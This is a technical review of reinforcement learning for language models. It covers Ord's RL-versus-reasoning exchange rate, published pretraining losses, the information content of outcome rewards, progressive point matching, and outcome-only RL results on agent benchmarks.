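On the MATH problems, the newer model's longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. The gain from longer answers works out to 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the newer model's 6-point gain at equal length about equals the gain from doubling the number of tokens.

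Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the improvement to RL and half to longer reasoning. They measured RL's contribution by turning off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's separate reasoning stage. The model still wrote about twice as much working in its answers as the older model did, so their figure for RL included some benefit from extra tokens. Ord's method removes that benefit.

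Ord's percentages measure how much of the improvement requires longer output at each use, not what caused it. The older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, in which case RL was necessary for nearly all 34 points on the MATH problems. The comparison also leaves out whatever Sonnet 3.6 gained from its own post-training. A straight line can't be accurate near 0 or 100 percent, although Ord says the gain at equal length stays much smaller than the gain from longer output with any reasonable curve. He had only one pair of models and lacked the data to test whether tenfold more RL would change the split.

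Epoch AI accepts that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs. It thinks Ord may underestimate the gains from inference, because he mostly leaves out other uses of it, such as sampling many answers and choosing the best. But it says RL also lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. These tasks often need more steps anyway. Ord's exchange rate can't apply to them, because extra tokens couldn't have substituted for RL.

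### Will longer reasoning stay expensive?

If the best results take 30 times as many tokens, they cost about 30 times as much each time someone uses the model. Ord expects this to change the economics of AI, because companies incur this cost with every answer and can't spread it over more sales. Epoch AI replies that the price of a given level of performance falls quickly, very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Developers lower it by training small models to imitate large ones, running them with more efficient software on cheaper chips, and teaching them to reason more concisely.

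Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 percent accuracy. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a 30-fold increase would be offset in about a year and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, since very small models may never be capable enough for some work. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

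The two arguments are about different costs. Epoch AI's figures show that a capability becomes cheaper after it first appears, which matters most for how widely people will use it. Ord is concerned with the newest capabilities, which could still be expensive at first even if all the older ones became cheap. Epoch AI notes that whether this limits their use also depends on what human workers would charge for the same work.

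Ord argues that longer reasoning gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. If that were the only kind of progress left, every harder problem would need a longer answer. But Epoch AI notes that models are also quickly getting better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, the computation that produces one token. This could shorten the answers to some problems that used to need long ones. RL doesn't seem to be causing this improvement.

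### Large gains at the same pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on November 22, 2026, and Kaplan released Anthropic's on December 4. These losses help separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining. Developers can measure them before RL begins, so if two models have the same loss but different scores, the difference must come from something other than how well their base models predict text.

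OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 40 percent. OpenAI measures the loss on code from its own codebase. The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because a loss depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

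Anthropic also scored both companies' models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
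| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 ("3.6") | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. It also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, whose base model was better at predicting text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Kaplan uses the same comparison to argue against limiting AI development by pretraining loss alone, since such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

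A smaller reversal occurred among Anthropic's 2026 models. Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse loss than an unreleased model from August (0.243 versus 0.238) but a higher score (177.4 versus 175.8). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so comparisons within a company are more reliable than comparisons between companies.

These scores also include the effect of longer reasoning, since o1 and o3 reason at length before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 do not. The loss doesn't include this effect, because a model's chain of thought doesn't reduce its perplexity, according to the summary of Pachocki's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The 22 points therefore combine the two sources of improvement that Ord tried to separate. The two Claude models he compared have the same loss, which supports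 his assumption that they share a base model.

The data aren't enough to determine how much each unit of RL compute adds. The fairest comparison is between o1 and o3, which have nearly the same loss but differ about tenfold in RL compute. Their scores differ by 6.5 points. But OpenAI could also have changed its training data, tasks and methods between the two models. If any of those changes helped, the extra compute accounts for less than 6.5 points.

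The pretraining compute used to reach each loss is missing too. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOPs. GPT-4.5, with a better base model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Without the FLOPs, nobody outside OpenAI can compare the pretraining compute needed for that gain with the RL compute needed for a similar one.

### Loss fell faster in 2026, but scores didn't speed up to match

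*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's pretraining losses. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR puts the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times and found no comparable acceleration in ECI scores.

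If the loss determined capability, scores should have sped up as well. Perhaps they didn't because RL and longer reasoning were already raising them quickly before 2026, while the loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Better pretraining may then have produced more of the gains in 2026. But that would mean RL was adding less than before, and OpenAI has published nothing to show whether it was. A given reduction in loss may also raise ECI by fewer points for today's models than for earlier ones.

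Some of the change in loss could come from how OpenAI measured it. Ord suspects this, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. OpenAI has said it had little held-out text to test on. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 tokens rather than 1,000, an equally good model's loss rises from 0.90 to 1.00, because the same total error is averaged over fewer tokens. This could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It matters less for comparing GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which came after the switch.

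The faster decline may also be temporary. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research all at once, starting with a model known as Spud in about March 2026. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up after a delay.

In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suggests that both changes came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and also links it to reasoning models.

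The losses support this explanation for OpenAI's models, because o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. The evidence is less clear for Anthropic because its models' loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so better pretraining could account for part of the speedup.

In October 2025, Ord thought that pretraining had stalled and that developers would have to rely mainly on longer reasoning once RL became too expensive. OpenAI's losses up to GPT-5.2 support the claim that pretraining had stalled. But OpenAI's loss then dropped to 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, so better base models were still possible. Ord's own exchange rate also implies that extra compute is best used for pretraining once RL is no longer cheap. It is unclear how much of the recent drop came from extra compute, since Kaplan credits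 better algorithms with most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years.

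## How much can a model learn from one reward at the end of a long task?

An outcome reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit of information, whether the rollout took a hundred tokens or a million. Longer tasks therefore give a model less to learn from per unit of compute. The size of this reduction depends mainly on how the pass rate changes with task length. If the model makes mistakes at a constant rate per step, successes become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer, and almost no learning signal remains, whereas the reduction is much smaller if the pass rate stays steady.

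### Bits per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the result is less of a surprise and conveys less on average. For a pass rate *p*, the average information in one pass-or-fail reward is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail reward conveys an average of 1 bit per rollout at a pass rate of 50 percent, 0.29 bits at 5 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent. At 1 percent, a success conveys 6.6 bits, but there are 99 failures for each success, and each failure conveys about 0.014 bits. Swapping the pass and failure rates doesn't change the average, so a task the model passes 99 percent of the time also yields only 0.08 bits per rollout.

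Ord used this limit to compare RL with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from predicting one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text. A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens offers at most 1 bit in total, or 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that agents working at the limit of their abilities use about a million tokens per rollout, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

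Dividing 3 bits by these two figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord puts the overall gap at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training. His figure of 3 bits may be high for current models. OpenAI's latest pretraining loss of 0.761 is equivalent to 1.1 bits per token, though that loss is on code, which may be easier to predict than other text. Using 1.1 bits would make the gap about three times smaller, which hardly matters for a gap this large.

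### Why a few bits can go a long way

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run shows that the ratio of reward information to pretraining information is a poor guide to results. The run's 5.3 million rollouts yielded at most 5.3 million bits about whether answers were correct, or about two thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text provided about 5.5 terabytes of information, some 8 million times as much. The run still raised the model's accuracy on the AIME about fivefold.

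Part of the explanation is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord points out that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little value. RL also starts from a model that already has many of the skills it needs. If the model knows two ways to attack a problem, it can learn from one bit which of them worked.

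The ratio also compares upper limits, and a model may learn much less than the limit allows. Ord used rough figures for GPT-4 to check whether pretraining comes close to its limit. A model with a trillion parameters can store around 30 trillion bits. GPT-4 trained on around 10 trillion tokens, so it had room for about 3 bits per token, which is also how much he thinks it could learn from each token. This shows that the model had room for most of the information, but not how much it actually stored.

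Ord suspects that RL's low information rate mainly limits the breadth of what a model learns. Pretraining teaches a model about thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind, while RL mostly improves the skills they chose to train. DeepMind's Go program, for example, played far better than any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Ord's hypothesis fits Tan and colleagues' finding that RL on mathematics did little for coding or science. If he is right, a developer can get very good results on long coding tasks from a few million bits of information but shouldn't expect those results to carry over to other kinds of long task.

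More detailed scores could raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

### Small errors over many steps

The pass rate usually falls as tasks get longer. The simplest way to describe this is to assume that a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and that the model gets each one right independently with the same probability *p*. The pass rate is then *p*ⁿ.

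| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 6.6 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

The last column gives the task length at which the model passes half the time:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth makes the half-success length about ten times as long. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it raises the half-success length from 69 steps to 693. This length differs from METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people, but the two would rise together if tasks that take people longer also need more steps.

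Long tasks are a good way to detect small differences in reliability. If a model succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, a pass/fail reward for a single step yields 0.08 bits of information, while one for a 69-step task, which the model passes 50 percent of the time, yields 1 bit. Scoring each of the 69 steps separately would yield about 5.6 bits from the same rollout.

### The signal-to-noise theorem

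Each rollout pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Part of that push is consistent across rollouts and improves the model, and the rest is random. In a paper from September 2026, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how the ratio between the two depends on the number of steps. They assume that the model attempts each of *n* steps once, succeeds at each with independent probability *p*, and earns a reward only if it completes the whole task. The signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout's update *g* is then

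$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[g]|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(g)}} = \Theta\!\left(p^{\,n/2}\right)$$

where Θ means "grows or shrinks in proportion to".

Only successful rollouts contribute to the update, and they make up a share *p*ⁿ of the total, so the average update shrinks in proportion to *p*ⁿ. The standard deviation shrinks only as the square root of that share, *p*^(n/2), as it does for any rare event. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation therefore shrinks as *p*^(n/2). This calculation omits GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward, but when successes are rare that average is close to zero and subtracting it changes little.

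Averaging over *N* rollouts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √*N*. To keep the signal equally clear as tasks get longer, *N* must grow in proportion to *p*⁻ⁿ, where *p* is the reliability per step and *n* is the number of steps. At 90 percent reliability, a 50-step task needs about 68 times as many rollouts as a 10-step task, and a 100-step task needs about 13,000 times as many. At 99 percent, the 100-step task needs only 2.5 times as many as the 10-step task. If a 100-step rollout uses ten times as much compute as a 10-step one, total compute rises 130,000-fold at 90 percent reliability and 25-fold at 99 percent. Whether outcome rewards can train a model on long tasks therefore depends heavily on how reliable the model already is.

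### Rewarding intermediate results

Fu and colleagues propose to get around the problem with progressive point matching, which rewards a rollout for the intermediate results it reaches. A language model first extracts a list of such results from a reference solution, for example a lemma or the value of an unknown. During training, a judge counts how many of them the rollout has reached by the end of each segment. The reward for segment *k* is the increase in that count, φ:

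$$\hat r_k = \phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$$

Suppose the reference solution contains five results, the last of which is the answer. A rollout that reaches the first three in its first segment and no more in its second earns 3 for the first segment and 0 for the second, whereas an outcome reward would give the whole rollout 0.

Partial credit can teach a model to collect intermediate results instead of finishing the task. A rollout that reaches four intermediate results but never finishes might earn more than one that finds the answer by a shorter route with only two. Fu and colleagues prevent this by also giving credit for any result that later progress has made unnecessary, so any route to the answer earns all five points. The segment rewards add up to the final count, which can equal five only if the rollout reaches the answer. The best policy is therefore to reach the answer every time, as it is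 under an outcome reward. The proof assumes that some policy can do this. If the token limit makes the answer unreachable, the best policy is to collect as many intermediate results as possible.

In theory, rewarding partial progress instead of only the outcome removes the exponential growth in the number of rollouts needed. If every token gets credit for the rollout's total progress, the signal-to-noise ratio falls only as 1/√*n*, under certain conditions on how the steps depend on one another, so the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to *n*. Giving each segment its own credit brings a smaller further gain. The ratio then grows as √*n* for separate subproblems and stays constant for a chain in which each step needs the one before.

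In a chain, however, most of the signal comes from the early steps. If the model completes each step correctly 90 percent of the time, a rollout gets through about nine steps before its first failure, however long the task is. Training will rarely provide any signal about step 100 until the model gets much better at the steps before it.

Fu and colleagues tested progressive point matching on two synthetic tasks whose length they could control. In one, the model solved *n* separate arithmetic puzzles and earned the outcome reward only if it solved them all. In the other, it applied a sequence of operations to a matrix, where one mistake made every later result wrong. On both tasks, the model learned faster with progressive point matching than with an outcome reward. The advantage grew with *n*, and it grew faster on the separate puzzles, as the theory predicts.

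A third test used GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems with *n* links between the given facts and the answer. Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 400 million tokens.

| Reward added in training | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 | *n* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
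| Point matching, whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The outcome reward did about as well as point matching on the shortest problems, but it barely improved on the untrained model on the longer ones. Rewarding logically consistent segments didn't help either, perhaps because a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer.

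These results show that partial credit is a useful addition to an outcome reward, but not that it can replace one. The runs with extra rewards also kept the outcome reward, and when Fu and colleagues removed it from point matching, the success rate on the longest problems fell from 19.1 to 6.3 percent. They found that the outcome reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit. Point matching also used a reference solution for each problem and a Gemini model as the judge, which plain GRPO didn't have. The runs were also short, by default 150 updates of 128 rollouts each, or about 19,000 rollouts in all. A much longer run with outcome rewards alone might have produced enough successes for the model to start learning.

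On very hard mathematics problems, a model learned with partial credit but not without it. Fu and colleagues chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With outcome rewards, about 0.2 percent of rollouts were usable for training, compared with about 95 percent with point matching, which gives partial credit. The model trained with point matching also did better than one trained with the strongest alternative, which put the beginning of the reference solution into half the prompts.

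The model did best after training with a limit of 4,000 tokens, even though the test allowed 16,000. With 8,000 tokens, it could finish only occasionally, and it learned to cut its reasoning short and guess. With 4,000, it could never finish, so it could earn rewards only by making progress.

Point matching helped less on a set of easier problems. It raised the pass rate on the training problems to 25.8 percent, compared with 20.3 percent for plain GRPO. On unseen problems from the same collection, the pass rates were 45.9 percent with point matching and 44.1 percent with plain GRPO. Plain GRPO did slightly better on the 2025 AIME.

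### How far the exponential applies

The constant-error model exaggerates the difficulty of many real tasks, because steps are rarely independent. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that has made a successful search is much more likely to find the right answer, while a failed search can sharply lower its chances. Successful steps then cluster in some rollouts and failed steps in others. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of steps right on half its tasks and 80 percent on the other half, for an average of 89.5 percent. If every step had that average success rate, the model would pass a 50-step task 0.4 percent of the time. With the actual split, it passes about 30 percent of 50-step tasks, nearly all from the easier half. The model learns well from that half but almost never gets a reward on the other.

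Many steps also carry little risk. Formatting an output or listing the files in a folder seldom ruins a task, whereas choosing the wrong way to debug a program often does. Zhang calls these decisive steps bifurcation points and cites evidence that they make up a small fraction of an agent's decisions. If a rollout of 100 turns has five such points, and the model gets each right 90 percent of the time, the pass rate is 59 percent, compared with 0.003 percent if all 100 turns were that risky. The *n* in the formula should therefore count the steps where the model has a real chance of failing, and the number of turns or tokens can be a poor estimate of that count.

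Agents can also recover from mistakes, but the theorem assumes only one attempt at each step. If an agent gets 10 percent of steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective reliability per step is 99 percent. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 6.6 to 69 steps. Repairs take extra actions, so a rollout with more actions can have a higher chance of success. An agent can't recover from an error that is irreversible or that it never notices.

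The theorem describes only one moment of a training run, because reliability changes during training. At 90 percent reliability per step, about one rollout in 194 completes a 50-step task. At 95 percent, about one in 13 does, and at 99 percent more than half do. The exponential decline in success rate with task length is therefore mostly an obstacle early in training. If the model gets past that period, it will learn faster until successes become so common that the rewards again carry little information.

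Zhang warns against any universal multiplier linking training noise to task length, because the noise depends on the method, on how the updates from different actions relate to one another, and on which rollouts the model produces. In the same survey, Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, assuming that variance grows in proportion to the number of turns. The warning applies to this estimate too, so it is best read as an illustration. Measuring noise by its standard deviation, as Fu and colleagues do, gives a factor of 10.

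Zhang's rough figure and Fu and colleagues' exponential also rest on different assumptions. Zhang keeps the spread of the rewards fixed as tasks get longer, which in effect keeps the pass rate fixed. Fu and colleagues keep the reliability of each step fixed, so the pass rate falls sharply. A developer who always picks tasks that the model passes about half the time is in Zhang's situation, where longer tasks make learning harder but still manageable. A developer who gives today's model tasks ten times as long may be in the situation Fu and colleagues describe.

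Even at a healthy pass rate, group-relative methods have an extra source of noise on long tasks. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline for every action in a rollout, but the model's chance of success changes along the way. Suppose that chance is 30 percent at the start and 80 percent after a good search. If the rollout succeeds, GRPO gives each later action an advantage of +0.7, although +0.2 would be fairer because success was already likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that the extra variance grows with the square of the gap between the group's average and the current chance of success. In their search experiment, this gap grew as they allowed more turns. They also found that GRPO became unstable on longer interactions, while PPO, which estimates the chance of success at each point, stayed stable but learned more slowly.

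### Outcome and process supervision in theory

If outcome rewards contain so little information, feedback on every step should be far better, and an influential 2023 experiment supported this view. *Let's Verify Step by Step* trained some reward models on ratings of each step and others on final answers, then used each model to pick the best of 500 solutions per mathematics problem. Step ratings produced clearly better reward models at every amount of data. But the experiment tested choosing among finished solutions, not RL, and checking only final answers sometimes gave credit to faulty reasoning that reached the correct answer.

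Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision isn't fundamentally much harder, provided the data cover the relevant situations well. They consider a fixed collection of rollouts, each labeled only with its total reward. The learner looks for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up to the observed totals. It can then use any method designed for step rewards. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most of the order of

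$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{D}}$$

*H* is the number of steps, *D* the number of rollouts, |𝓡| the number of candidate rules, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. If *C* stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires at most about eight times as many rollouts. This growth is polynomial, much slower than the exponential growth in Fu and colleagues' theorem.

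Surprisingly, the data only need to cover individual states and actions, not whole rollouts. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a choice between two actions that lead to the same next state. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the new policy always chooses the better action. The new policy takes each better action twice as often as the random policy, so *C* is 2, but it produces the perfect sequence of 50 actions 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as often.

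A learner can infer the value of individual steps from total rewards because many rollouts pass through the same state with different beginnings and endings. If the learner's rule overvalues the steps in one beginning, an ending with the opposite error might hide the mistake in one rollout, but not in all of them, because the same endings also follow other beginnings.

The polynomial guarantee is of little use for language models if the state is all the text so far. Once two rollouts diverge, they never reach the same state again, so *C* becomes the ratio for whole rollouts, as Jia and colleagues point out. The guarantee still applies where different histories lead to the same situation, for example when two agents edit files in a different order and end up with the same program. Fu and colleagues use a similar idea when they treat two proofs of the same lemma as interchangeable for the rest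 of the solution.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to a learner that collects its own rollouts, as in ordinary RL. Given good coverage, the number of rollouts it needs again grows at most as the cube of the number of steps. But they also construct a two-step task where the structure of the reward means that learning from outcomes alone can take far more rollouts. The reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. The number of rollouts needed grows roughly as *d*² if the learner sees a reward after each step, but exponentially in *d* if it sees only the total, because the problem is then as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every choice earns the same reward.

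These results are compatible with Fu and colleagues' theorem because coverage can get exponentially worse as tasks get longer. In a chain of 50 steps at 90 percent reliability, the model completes the last step in one of every 194 rollouts, while an ideal policy always does. *C* is therefore at least 194, and for 100 steps it is at least about 38,000. Adding step rewards to the existing rollouts wouldn't fix this, since they would still contain few examples of the final steps. Progressive point matching helps because the model improves at the early steps, so its next rollouts get further.

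Jia and colleagues also assume that the final reward is a sum of step rewards. The number of subproblems solved is such a sum, but a pass-or-fail reward for solving all of them qualifies only if the state records whether everything so far has gone right. A model with a constant error rate seldom gets far into a long task without a mistake, so it seldom reaches the late states that record no errors. This is why replacing a pass-or-fail reward with a count of solved subproblems can turn exponential growth into polynomial growth, even when the model gets the count only at the end.

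The guarantees also apply to learners that work out a reward for each step, which GRPO doesn't do. Jia and colleagues suggest that when process supervision works better in practice, the reason is probably weaknesses in the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. If so, better algorithms could make more use of outcome rewards, but the proofs don't provide a practical method for large models. Chen, Jia and colleagues note that their general algorithm is computationally inefficient because of an optimization problem it has to solve.

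Developers can get step rewards from outcomes by restarting from the middle of a rollout. If 60 percent of continuations succeed from just before a step and 20 percent succeed from just after it, the step gets a reward of −0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this change in the chance of success leads to the best policy, whereas rewarding the chance of success can lead to a worse one. The extra continuations require more compute, and for agents the developer also has to restore the files, web pages or databases to their state at that point, which Zhang notes is often impossible.

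*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a moderate gap between final-answer and step-by-step feedback for the narrower problem of learning to judge whether a chain of reasoning is correct. A learner that sees only the final answer needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples as one that sees a label for each of the *n* steps, because it has to work out which step went wrong. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps, which matches the paper's own measurement, and 21.7 times as many for 100.

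### Effective horizon length

In a 2020 report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra predicted that training would take more compute on longer tasks. AI Futures Project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of "effective horizon length" as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measured this length in subjective seconds. For a language model, one subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, according to the French AI safety center CeSIA.

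In Cotra's forecast, training compute grows in proportion to the horizon length, the subjective time a model works for each piece of feedback, if everything else stays the same. A model that gets feedback every subjective second receives 3,600 pieces of feedback in the time a model rewarded once per subjective hour receives one. In one of her scenarios, a single data point covers several years. Cotra was unsure which horizon would matter. CeSIA gives her weights as 15 percent for short horizons, 30 percent for medium ones and 20 percent for long ones. According to Epoch AI, she also reserved 10 percent for the possibility that all her methods greatly underestimated the compute.

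Effective horizon length, as Cotra defines it, depends not only on the length of the task but also on how sparse and noisy the feedback is, how long an action's consequences take to play out, and how rare the important cases are. In the constant-error model, a single reward at the end of *n* steps would give an effective horizon that grows roughly as *n* times *p*⁻ⁿ, because each rollout is longer and the model needs more of them. If the per-step reliability *p* is 99.9 percent, a 100-step task would have an effective horizon about 11 times that of a 10-step task. At 90 percent, it would be about 130,000 times as long. Two models could therefore need very different amounts of training compute for the same task, and improving a model's reliability through pretraining or shorter tasks would shorten the effective horizon of a long task.

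## Can outcome rewards alone train agents on long tasks?

Outcome rewards alone can train agents on tasks of about 40 turns if the model already succeeds occasionally and the developer samples enough rollouts of each task. It is less clear that they make the best use of compute. In some experiments, partial credit added nothing, while in others agents learned much faster with it or learned only with it. The experiments also differed in models, tasks and amount of training, and none used tasks that take an agent days.

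### The case for a single reward

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for outcome rewards in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They argue that earlier attempts to train agents this way stalled because they used too few rollouts per task and training became unstable, not because the reward came only at the end.

A group-relative method learns from a task only if its group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* rollouts contains both is

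$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

where *p*ⁿ is the chance that every rollout succeeds and (1 − *p*)ⁿ the chance that every rollout fails.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

Most earlier work on agents used groups of 8 or fewer attempts per task. On a task with a 5 percent pass rate, all attempts fail in about two thirds of groups of 8, so those groups contribute nothing. Pu and colleagues think this is why some researchers found hard tasks harmful and dropped them from training.

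However, a larger group doesn't make successes more common. At a 5 percent pass rate, 32 rollouts contain 1.6 successes on average, whether the software treats them as one group or as four groups of eight. With four groups, nearly every success still contributes to the update, but failures in groups with no successes don't, and the signal is noisier. Among groups of eight that contain both outcomes, 83 percent have only one success, compared with 40 percent among groups of 32. When a group has only one success, that rollout determines most of the update, even if it succeeded by luck.

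Larger groups also don't help if the model has almost no chance of success. *Selective Rollout* (2026) sampled 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and found 25 groups with only failures at both 8 and 16 rollouts per task. If the model had a 5 percent chance of success on each of those 25 tasks, the number should have fallen by about a third with 16 rollouts, so its chance on most of them was probably close to zero.

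A developer can also vary the group size by task. *Orchard* (2026) generates rollouts in small batches until it has a group with a suitable mix of successes and failures, or reaches a limit. This avoids generating 32 rollouts when eight are enough.

### Training repeatedly on 90 tasks

Pu and colleagues ran their main experiment on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The agent writes and runs Python code over dozens of turns, and hidden tests then check whether it left the apps in the right state. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and the model attempted all of them at each of 90 updates.

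This much repetition can cause what Pu and colleagues call policy drift. The model settles into a few habits that earn reward and stops trying alternatives, so its rollouts become too similar to learn from. As precautions, they penalized the model for diverging from its base version and used each batch of rollouts for only one update, so the model never learned from an older version's behavior. They also gave every token equal weight in the loss. The usual method averages within each rollout first, which gives less weight to each token in a long rollout, and long rollouts often show the agent recovering from mistakes.

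Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, trained without worked examples to imitate. It trained on groups of 32 rollouts, and each rollout earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. With a limit of 50 turns, its score on the standard test set rose from 22.8 to 79.5 percent. A limit of 100 turns and a longer context raised this to 83.2 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for the base model under the same limits. In the single run submitted to the public leaderboard, the trained model scored 86.9 percent on the standard set and 67.6 percent on a harder one that includes unfamiliar apps, which put it in first place in February 2026.

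Pu and colleagues also conclude that RL taught the model to do things the base model couldn't, because 86.9 percent is far above the 58.9 percent that the base model solved within four attempts. But four attempts are too few to show this, because Yue and colleagues found that base models often caught up with RL-trained models only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

The approach also worked on software repair. Qwen3.5-9B trained on 5,639 tasks from code repositories that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems. Its score on that test rose from 31.3 to 47.9 percent. However, the reward also distinguished between kinds of failure. A wrong patch earned 0, while a crash, a timeout, or a missing or unusable patch earned −0.2. The model could therefore learn from a group of rollouts that all failed, if some earned 0 and others earned −0.2.

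### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld model six times, changing one part of the recipe each time.

| Change | Score on the standard test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
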